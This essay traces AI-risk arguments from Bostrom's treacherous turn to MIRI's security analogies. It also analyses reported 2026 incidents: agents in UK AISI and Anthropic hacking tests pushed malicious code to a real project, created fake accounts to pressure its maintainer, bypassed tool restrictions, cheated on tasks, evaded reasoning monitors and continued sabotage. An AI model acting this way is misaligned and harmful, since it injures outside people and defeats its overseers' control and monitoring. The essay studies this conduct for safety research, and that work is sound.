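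Bostrom imagined the treacherous turn coming after years of reassuring experience. In his scenario, early driverless vehicles have accidents, better ones have fewer, and people conclude that smarter machines are safer, which is true only until a machine is smart enough to deceive them.

He also applied the term to an AI that had never planned to deceive anyone. Its goal is to please its sponsor, and it is helpful until it becomes capable enough to discover that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It closely resembles Yudkowsky's AI that wanted smiles. Before the turn, such an AI has no secret plans for an inspection to find.

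The argument shows that good conduct under observation may prove little, but it doesn't show how often an AI would have goals worth hiding. The planned version also requires an AI capable enough to understand that people are testing it, care about something beyond the test, and conceal this successfully from its first attempt. Less capable systems with similar goals would presumably make clumsy attempts and get caught, which would warn people. Bostrom's story of the vehicles only partly answers this objection, by showing how people might attribute such warnings to a lack of intelligence.

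### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that lessons from computer security transfer poorly to the problem of giving a trained neural network good values. He reasoned that a person training a network, unlike a security engineer, faces no adversary, because the mathematical principles that govern training do not produce a new obstacle each time the trainer overcomes one.

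Pope thought the real problem was to build AIs that don't exploit loopholes in their instructions, and that researchers had made enormous progress on it. His example was the language model RoBERTa. When the examples in its final training fit both a superficial pattern and a grammatical one, it tends to learn the superficial pattern if its earlier training used little text, and the grammatical one if it used much more. This is directly relevant to the story of the tanks and the clouds, where the photographs also fitted two patterns. A network already trained on a lot of information about the world may learn the pattern people intend.

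A defender of the security view replied that training is a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the training examples. The defender agreed that this search isn't trying to trick anyone, but thought that most choices of examples and scoring rule would produce an AI with the wrong goals, so people would need the security mindset when making those choices. The defender also asked whether safety methods that work on a system that isn't thinking about them would still work on one that is. Pope accepted that a misaligned AI, once it existed, would be an adversary.

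So they disagreed mainly about an empirical question, how often training goes wrong. MIRI's researchers still expect it to go wrong. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that an AI that surpasses humans in every capacity is very likely to pursue goals, and that those goals are very likely to be wrong.

Some people who worry about the future have come to share part of Pope's optimism about present systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), Rohan Subramani estimated about a 90 percent chance that today's AIs try to do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He thought the remaining inputs could still push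 the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10 percent. Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted this and thought most of the risk came from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals. Subramani is worried about the worst case rather than the average, as in the example of the forgotten master password.

### A real attack during a British test

By 2026, researchers could observe capable AI agents. That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several of them could attack computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the technical report's figures of 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122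 attempts at two challenges. As far as AISI knows, none of them did real harm.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was tasked with retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off.

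Human error helped to open the gap. According to Cyber Daily, AISI explained that it had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. AISI had also not realised that it needed to forbid the models from manipulating people. These were accidental errors of the kind that reliability engineers study, which leaves the question of what sort of process then found and used the gap.

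The simplest explanation is that the model also made a blind error, since it described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise. AISI tested this explanation in the research behind UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited this summary at the point where the model was about to submit the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with a simulated internet. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, for a total of 225 runs. Separately, they asked each model about the maintainer.

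After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions in place. A false belief about the target therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

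The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many human programmers do. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model carry on. If each were equally likely to support either side, the chance of this would be about 1 in 33,000. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because some of the arguments are close variants of others and because a bad argument for the true conclusion is easier to overlook. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task.

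This conduct best fits a search for ways around obstacles. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs, which is some evidence that it was not deliberately opposing the people in charge. Three is still disturbing, given how plain the instruction was. Anthropic called the model's conduct in the incident "a severe form of dishonesty", and the fake accounts were certainly meant to deceive, but they were aimed at the maintainer, who was an obstacle to the model's task.

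The search also weakened the monitoring programs that companies use to read a model's reasoning and flag signs of harmful intent, though it may not have been aimed at them. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed similar conduct in another incident because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable, a result that a treacherous AI would have produced on purpose.

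### Stopping because the way is blocked

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI's researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each started with a summary of failed attempts, and an attack on an outsider was possible but not allowed. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

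| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
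| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The GPT models come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same clean record, but it means different things for each. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it did not expect an attack to work, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might well succeed. OpenAI's later models did attack more often. This is a small example of what Bostrom warned about, a system that behaves well only while it is weak, and it can happen without the system concealing anything. The stated reasons are only indicative, because the models often gave several and a model's written reasoning may not be what drives its behaviour.

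Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports four categories of milder conduct of the same type. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal. Most of these cases are searches for a way around an obstacle, but the form submission is harder to classify. It was a blind error if Claude thought the website was part of an exercise, but not if Claude knew the site was real and needed the form to finish its task.

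A similar dispute concerns four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that no model had decided to break out and that the models had simply believed what they read, which is a blind-error reading. Anthropic reported a result for Mythos 5 that counts against this reading. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged that harm was more likely but still attacked. The models' behaviour in the four incidents doesn't look like deliberate opposition either, because they stayed on the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never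 hid evidence of what they had done.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four incidents in the 481 million transcripts searched, or about one in 120 million. In a test by UK AISI, Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 percent of its runs. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic searched for severe cases and most of its transcripts offered no opportunity for one. The difference in opportunity is still informative, because blind errors should be spread fairly evenly over a model's work, whereas these were concentrated where the permitted route was closed and another was open. UK AISI had also found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

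Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien see the year's events as much closer to what they had predicted. Their *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) describes AI agents "breaking loose" inside OpenAI, with swarms of them coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. Such coordination goes well beyond the incidents at Anthropic, each of which involved a single copy of Claude. But cheating on a task is still a way of pursuing it. The case that the agents had aims of their own would be much stronger if they had kept gathering resources after solving the task or after someone withdrew it.

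### Looking for deliberate opposition

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has rated incidents separately for deceptiveness and for overreach, which it defines as how far an agent knowingly went beyond the limits its user intended (METR, 2026). Deliberate opposition would score high on both scales, with the deception directed at the people supervising the AI.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. They confirmed no case of it, in test runs that the models could not reliably tell from real use. In later tests, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 began sabotage on its own. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as an earlier model, Opus 4.6. AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they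 recognised that they were being tested.

Anthropic has published case studies in which a model followed a motivation of its own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. The acts it lists include altering records and hiding a change to code, which qualify as opposition. The case studies show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

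A well-meaning model may notice that a scenario is artificial, so recognising a test is not in itself a sign of opposition. It can, however, distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. In 89 percent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it received were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32 percent is hard to interpret. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead behave better than usual, and the test then understates the danger. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less, raised it far more often.

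XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about whether better training or recognition of the test explains this improvement. The answer affects how much can be inferred from runs without an attack. By the 3/n rule, 300 such runs suggest that Opus 5.5 would attack in fewer than about 1 percent of similar situations, if the runs are independent. If, for illustration, it recognised the test in 90 percent of them and would never attack when it did, only 30 runs would be informative, and the limit for situations it took to be real would be about 10 percent.

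OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in a November 2026 review, reported more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This is evidence of opposition only if the model evades monitors without being asked, because evading them on request shows only that it can.

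Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its safety case, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The first claim in that case is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had little confidence that the safeguards or the training kept the risk low, and were not sure that their own methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. An argument from limited ability is sound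 only while the limits last, because the treacherous turn that Bostrom described comes when they end.

### Observations that would settle it

Researchers can distinguish blind error from search by changing the obstacles. They could give a model the same hacking challenge with and without a permitted solution. If unsanctioned actions are equally common in both versions, they are probably errors. If they appear mainly when there is no permitted solution, and shift to another gap when someone closes the first, the model is searching. Similarly, resolving the dispute over the form on the website would depend on whether Claude still submitted it when the site was unmistakably real and Claude could finish the task without doing so.

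To tell whether a model is searching for gaps in its safeguards or opposing its overseers, one has to change what it believes about the overseers while holding everything else fixed. Suppose it behaves harmfully in one of 100 runs when it believes people are watching, and in 10 of 100 when it believes they are not. A difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 100 times. If the model also concealed what it had done, or continued after someone had clearly withdrawn the task, it would be hard to describe it as merely getting around an obstacle.

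Controlling a model's beliefs in this way is difficult. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on the tests. Researchers also cannot rely on what a model writes about its situation. OpenAI found that its models treated their surroundings as simulated in 0.76 percent of their real work inside the company, and Mythos 5 did so while attacking a real person. Finding the same conduct in watched and unwatched runs would be reassuring only if the researchers had first shown that the model could not tell which runs they had staged.

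## Which kind of analogy dominated the early texts

Most early writers argued from stories about wishes, from evolution or from the theory of rational choice, rather than from comparisons with bridges, reactors or spacecraft. They used engineering and security for an occasional example. Few based their case on a comparison with intruders, although an AI agent that looks for ways around an obstacle resembles an intruder more than a failing bridge. Comparisons with security became more important around 2012 and 2013 but did not displace the older arguments.

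### Fourteen texts

The evidence for this is a small sample of fourteen texts from 2001 to 2014. Ten of them had appeared by the end of 2012. A bibliography of AI risk that Muehlhauser compiled that year has 89 entries, so at least 79 of its entries are outside the sample. Yudkowsky wrote or took part in six of the fourteen texts, and Bostrom wrote or co-wrote another four, so the sample largely reflects the habits of two men.

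The sample of texts is also lopsided. Six were included because they contain prominent comparisons with engineering or security: *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, Dai's post about Szabo, Yampolskiy and Fox's paper, Muehlhauser's post on the security mindset and the October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy. The other eight were included because they are well-known statements about the future of AI, regardless of the analogies they use.

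Two of the eight are early papers by Bostrom. *Existential risks* (2002) argued that threats to humanity's survival have features that make ordinary risk management ineffective. One of its examples is a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) said that superintelligence "would not be just another technological development", a view that gives little reason to compare it to ordinary engineering such as bridge building.

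Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) starts with a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off, and derives this behaviour from economists' theory of rational choice. That same year, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether a single AI could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky argued largely from natural selection and the human brain, and Hanson from the history of economic growth. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) is a short introduction to the subject for readers of a philosophy magazine. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who set out to find an owl to serve them before they know how to tame one.

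In the table, a comparison counts as carrying the argument if the conclusion would lose much of its support without it, and as illustrative if a reader could follow the reasoning without it.

| Year | Text | Main comparisons | Threat implied | Role of engineering or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* | Toll bridge, flipped bits | Faults and programmers' mistakes | Reliability carries |
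| 2002 | Bostrom, *Existential risks* | Other threats to survival | A mistaken goal | Neither |
| 2003 | Bostrom, *Ethical Issues* | A maker of paperclips | A goal without philanthropy | Neither |
| 2004 | Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | Genies, a diamond in a box | A wish granted too literally | Neither; wishes carry |
| 2006 | Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk | Fermi's pile, tanks, root access | Runaway growth, misunderstood goals | Reliability carries; security illustrates |
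| 2008 | Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* | Rational agents, a chess robot | Self-protection and a hunger for resources | Neither; economics carries |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate | Evolution, farming, industry | One AI outgrowing the world | Neither; history carries |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks* | Gandhi, Deep Blue, the first replicator | Indifference, feigned benevolence | Neither |
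| 2012 | Dai, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* | Ciphers, secure software | Hostile programs | Security carries |
| 2012 | Yampolskiy and Fox, *Safety Engineering* | Safety engineering, confinement | Faults, an escaping AI | Both carry |
| 2013 | Muehlhauser for MIRI, *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* | Shoplifting, SmartWater | Flaws that a search will find | Security carries |
| 2013 | Conversation about MIRI's strategy | Autopilots, a robot on Mars | Costly error, context change | Reliability illustrates |
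| 2014 | Muehlhauser and Bostrom | Aliens, chimpanzees, the atomic bomb | An AI that needs our resources | Neither |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Sparrows and an owl, genies | Good behaviour until the AI is strong | Neither |

Three texts base at least part of their argument on reliability analogies and three on security analogies, with Yampolskiy and Fox's paper counted in both groups. Eight texts rely on neither. The share among all early texts was probably higher, because six of the fourteen texts here were included for their analogies.

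None of the other eight texts relies on either kind of analogy. They are not a random sample of the literature, but even if they were, finding no such analogies in eight texts would be compatible with a true share of up to 31 percent, because 0.69^8 ≈ 0.05. Arguments from engineering or security were therefore probably in the minority, but the sample is too small to show that they were rare.

Engineering language dominated Yudkowsky's texts of 2001 and 2006, but it did not dominate throughout. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which he wrote in between, hardly uses engineering comparisons.

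### Genies, Gandhi and chimpanzees

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* discusses what an AI should do for people once someone knows how to build a safe one. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A servant who hands him box A has obeyed him without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was. He proposes that an AI should act on the volition of humanity, which is roughly what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He advises anyone who finds a genie's bottle to lock it away unless the genie takes volition into account.

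The proposal generalises Fred's case, so the argument depends on the comparison. Fred's servant is neither broken nor hostile. Yudkowsky did not put human enemies first either. When asked what would happen if terrorists wrote an AI, he answered that he would worry about them after he had finished worrying about "brilliant young well-intentioned university AI researchers". He thought the researchers were far more likely to write one first, and that the outcome would be the same.

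The 2010 paper uses different examples. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that nobody could tell from inspecting Deep Blue, the chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might still reveal that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. The example illustrates their hope of guaranteeing an AI's motives, though not its success. They expect most AIs to protect their goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. They also suggest that humans are to intelligence what the first self-copying molecule was to life, crude but important because they came first.

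Muehlhauser and Bostrom compare people facing a superintelligence with chimpanzees, who are in no position to negotiate with humans. They also ask why people could not simply confine a dangerous AI, a question from computer security. Their first objection is that this would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. Their second comes from the economics of competition and would apply even if confinement worked perfectly. A team that had confined its AI would probably have rivals close behind it, who might be less careful, so confinement might only delay the danger. Muehlhauser and Bostrom would still use confinement as an extra precaution during development.

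Word counts agree with this reading, as far as they go. These are the numbers of words beginning with each string in four of the texts, leaving out titles, notes and references:

| Text | engineer- | secur- | adversar- | evolution- | genie- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks* (2010) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
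| *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* (2013) | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 2013 post is only about a page long, and half of its ten references to security are in a quotation from Schneier. The 2010 paper refers to security once, in a list of tools that researchers might use to model the risks.

Such counts can mislead in both directions. All three uses of "engineering" in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* refer to designing the AI, and none compares that work with building a physical structure. The only use of "attack" in *Why We Need Friendly AI* refers to attacking the problem. More seriously, a text can describe an adversary without using any of these words. The 2010 paper warns that unsafe AIs might "actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", since people would otherwise destroy them. A search for "adversary" would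 miss this passage, which describes the treacherous turn four years before Bostrom's book.

The same is true of several other texts in the sample. Omohundro's robot resists its owners, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom expect an AI to see humans as a threat to its plans. By 2010 the idea that an AI might work against people was common among these writers, who reached it by asking what a rational agent would do to achieve its goals. Few of them compared the problem with computer security.

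### The rise of security language

The three texts in which a security analogy carries the argument all date from 2012 or 2013. If three texts out of fourteen were picked at random, the chance that all of them would be among the six from 2012 or later is

(6 × 5 × 4) / (14 × 13 × 12) ≈ 0.055,

or about 1 in 18. This is modest evidence of a change, and weaker than it looks because two of the three were at hand for the sample precisely because they are about security. Security had also appeared earlier, in Yudkowsky's remarks about untrusted hardware in 2001 and root access in 2006. What was new in 2012 was that people rested whole arguments on it.

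MIRI's publication lists provide a check that does not depend on the choice of texts. According to its *2013 in review* (2014) and *2014 review* (2015), the institute and its collaborators produced 45 papers, chapters, reports and analytical posts in 2013, two of which have "security" in their titles. The lists for 2014 contain 34, none with the word in its title. The technical papers have titles from decision theory and mathematical logic, such as *Toward idealized decision theory* and *Tiling agents in causal graphs*. Titles are a crude guide to contents, but these lists show little sign that security came to dominate.

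MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (October 2013), the second of the 2013 titles, describes a cryptographic protocol that its designers had called "provably secure". Others then broke it easily, because the four-page proof of one theorem contained an error nobody had noticed. The post gives a similar warning about software called "provably safe". It uses security, alongside safety engineering, as an example of a general lesson about proofs.

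*Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, a 2014 essay from MIRI, combines the engineering and security analogies more closely. It starts with the difficulty of checking a Mars rover that must act without a human pilot, but its most worrying case is an AI that acts as an adversary. It argues that a general AI brings a hazard that ordinary software does not, because it has to model its programmers and may try to look safer to them than it is. The essay recommends restricted outputs, tripwires and similar checks, but adds that the AI may use its abilities to find loopholes in them unless it helps to regulate itself.

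Security language became more common, mostly in 2012 and 2013 and mostly in informal writing. Many texts still relied on neither engineering nor security analogies, including both of the sample's 2014 texts.

### Cryptographers, philosophers and film villains

The writers' backgrounds partly explain this. Dai was a cryptographic programmer and Yampolskiy ran a cybersecurity laboratory, so two of the three texts that rely on security analogies came from people who had worked in the field. Bostrom is a philosopher, and philosophers commonly argue from imaginary cases, such as a paperclip maker or a genie.

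Another likely reason these writers avoided security analogies is that they were tired of having their work confused with film plots, which hurt their cause. Yudkowsky had attacked the "adversarial attitude" in 2001. The 2010 paper has a section headed "Indifference, Not Malice", which dismisses the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and says the more plausible danger is that AIs will have other uses for the resources people need. Writers who had argued that AI would not hate people may have hesitated to compare it with a criminal. The timing fits, but none of these texts gives this reason, so it remains a guess.

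By 2013, Omohundro had shown how an agent could have reasons to resist people without any ill will. The 2014 essay on safety engineering explains deception in the same way. It calls an AI "deceptive" if it finds, while planning, that some human misconception is useful, and the AI's reasons need not resemble a human's. Writers who described deception this way could borrow from computer security without portraying the AI as a villain.

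MIRI's own work was changing too. In the transcript *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2013), Muehlhauser says he moved from strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013. The institute wanted to create a new field and left more of the public outreach to others. MIRI wrote its post on the security mindset partly to recruit staff, and described the habit of asking how a result might fail as one of the traits it looked for. The rise of security language in 2013 therefore had as much to do with how researchers should think as with what an AI would do.

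### What MIRI asked the specialists

In July 2013 Muehlhauser began publishing interviews with experts in other fields. There were 16 by the end of the year and 54 in 2014. Each took a few hours of staff time, while an in-depth analytical post took between 10 and 60 hours. MIRI gave several reasons for doing this kind of work, including testing its assumptions and getting to know researchers who might help later.

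It seems more likely that an interest in security led to the interviews than that the interviews caused the change. Of the 16 interviews in 2013, only one was about secure software. In it, Muehlhauser asked Greg Morrisett, a computer scientist at Harvard, about the October post on proofs, so the post must have come first. Morrisett agreed with the post, and MIRI concluded that the interview had weakly confirmed some of its assumptions. Most of the other conversations with security specialists took place in 2014.

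In MIRI's *Greg Morrisett on Secure and Reliable Systems*, Morrisett describes a project called SAFE, which set out to redesign programming languages, operating system and hardware together. One of its aims was to stop secrets leaking. A program must not send out your password, and it must not send it backwards or send every other letter either. Since nobody can list all such tricks, researchers use a definition called non-interference. If p is the public data, s the secret and O(p, s) everything an unauthorised outsider can observe, then

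O(p, s) = O(p, s′) for every s and s′.

Replacing the secret with any other would not change what the outsider sees. This must hold for every possible secret, so a low average rate of leaks does not satisfy it.

When asked about intelligent systems, Morrisett said he had not given them much thought. He suspected that the first challenge was to build models that allow for more failures than could really happen, much as cryptographers model adversaries. In this analogy, the adversary is a way to guard against failure in general, so one can accept it without believing that the AI will be an adversary.

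The most consistent advice from experts on both sides was to design safety in from the start. Morrisett's example was qmail, an email program whose author had designed it for security. He knew of one bug in it that might lead to a security problem, and had lost count of such bugs in its older rival, sendmail. He added that starting over is often too expensive, as with the 50 million lines of Windows XP. Gerwin Klein told MIRI that verifying a finished system, which he had heard called "post-mortem verification", was too late because people could not easily fix the problems revealed by the proof.

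In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (2014), Muehlhauser described two "cultures" among AI scientists. People in the first build a working system and try to make it safe near the end, while people in the second think strong guarantees are generally possible only if designers plan for safety from the beginning. He placed most machine learning researchers in the first group and people who work on safety-critical systems in the second. This division is separate from the one between reliability and security. Kathleen Fisher, whom he put in the second group, managed a US military research programme that, as MIRI notes, sought "appropriate safety and security properties" together. A spacecraft and a cipher are equally good examples for someone arguing mainly against the first culture, which may be why MIRI so often mentioned them together.

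Muehlhauser also looked to security for a precedent for starting early, which has little to do with adversaries. In MIRI's *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), he asked whether anyone had ever worked on a security problem one or two decades before it became pressing. Schell, a retired US Air Force colonel who had helped found the government's computer security centre, said yes. The military had long needed computers that could hold secrets while serving users who were not allowed to see them. A report in 1970 set out the problem, and a panel in 1972 planned a programme of research. Butler Lampson did not name it the "confinement problem" until 1973, and Yampolskiy later applied the term to AI.

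Schell also said that he did not expect to find many examples, and that even the few he knew were not notable for producing results that met the challenge when it came. Intel had built protection into its processors based on early security research, at a time when space on a chip was scarce, but hardly any operating system used it. In 2001 Schell had listed six hard problems, including hidden "trap doors" in hardware and leaks through the timing of a program's actions, and in 2014 he still thought the list was reasonable.

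He blamed a lack of money and people who did not really want highly secure systems. Companies earn a lot from patching weak products, intelligence agencies can exploit the holes, and researchers may prefer their problems unsolved. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* cites his interview for "a few other success cases" of early work. That summary is generous, because his history supports the claim that people can identify a problem decades ahead but gives much less reason to expect that they will use the solution.

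Another specialist told MIRI that in computer security, someone usually knows that a weakness exists but not how long an attacker will take to exploit it. This pattern fits AI poorly, since in 2014 there was no powerful AI in which to find a weakness. MIRI used the security comparison differently when it interviewed Allan Friedman, an expert on cyberwar. It said it chose the subject because of the regulatory and social issues cyberwar might raise.

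In mid-2014, MIRI gave the interviews a lower priority because of diminishing returns. The interviews had supplied methods, contacts and some history, but had produced little progress on whether an AI would attack its own safeguards, since hardly any of the specialists had studied that question.

### After 2014

Engineering language remained in use after the change. A later appeal to donors, *MIRI update and fundraising case*, divides research on AI into "high reliability", "value specification" and "error tolerance". The first and last terms would fit in an aircraft manual. Interest in security also continued. The funder Open Philanthropy asked Steinhardt whether any security research seemed unimportant in the near term but could matter once AI was much more capable. Muehlhauser had asked Schell nearly the same question.

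Yudkowsky developed the security comparison most fully in the 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. An ordinary programmer keeps looking for better places to hide the password file, but the expert in the dialogue prefers not to store passwords at all. The computer instead stores f(x), where x is the password and f is a one-way function, so a thief who steals the file still has to guess the password. When someone types a password, the computer applies f to it and compares the result with the stored value.

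The computer can also add a different random number, called a salt, to each password before applying f. Without salts, a thief can calculate f for a million common passwords once and compare the results with every user's entry. Salts force him to repeat the work for each user, which means ten billion calculations for 10,000 users.

The expert prefers this design because it no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Extra defences behind it are welcome, but several weak ones are no substitute for it. She says an intern at the US National Security Agency would crack twenty amateur codes, applied one after another, in an afternoon.

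Yudkowsky then steps out of the dialogue to apply this to AI. Someone had told him that an AI was unlikely to gain much power while it ran unattended overnight. He replied that programmers should not have to guess how fast it might improve. They should build it to suspend itself after a certain amount of improvement until one of them has checked the result. This is close to the automatic brake he had recommended in 2001, though he now described it in different terms. He had then defended planning for a sudden takeoff by comparing it with the design load of a bridge. In both versions people depend on the brake working as they intended, and Yudkowsky acknowledges in the dialogue that it might not.

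By 2025 Yudkowsky was using both kinds of comparison together. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares discuss space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security in a single chapter. They argue that AI combines the difficulties of all three: engineers cannot reach a probe to repair it after launch, a reactor can change faster than its operators can react, and attackers look for inputs that a programmer never considered.

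Reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that its argument for a single attempt depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which the book does little to defend. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument does not need a leap, because even with gradual progress there is a difference between AIs that people can still correct and AIs that could overpower them. Harms is right about that difference, but Collier's objection still weakens the comparison with a probe. If progress is gradual, people can launch many probes that differ only slightly from the one that must not fail. Her objection weakens the comparison with computer security less, because an attacker can exploit a rare flaw even in a system that has improved slowly.
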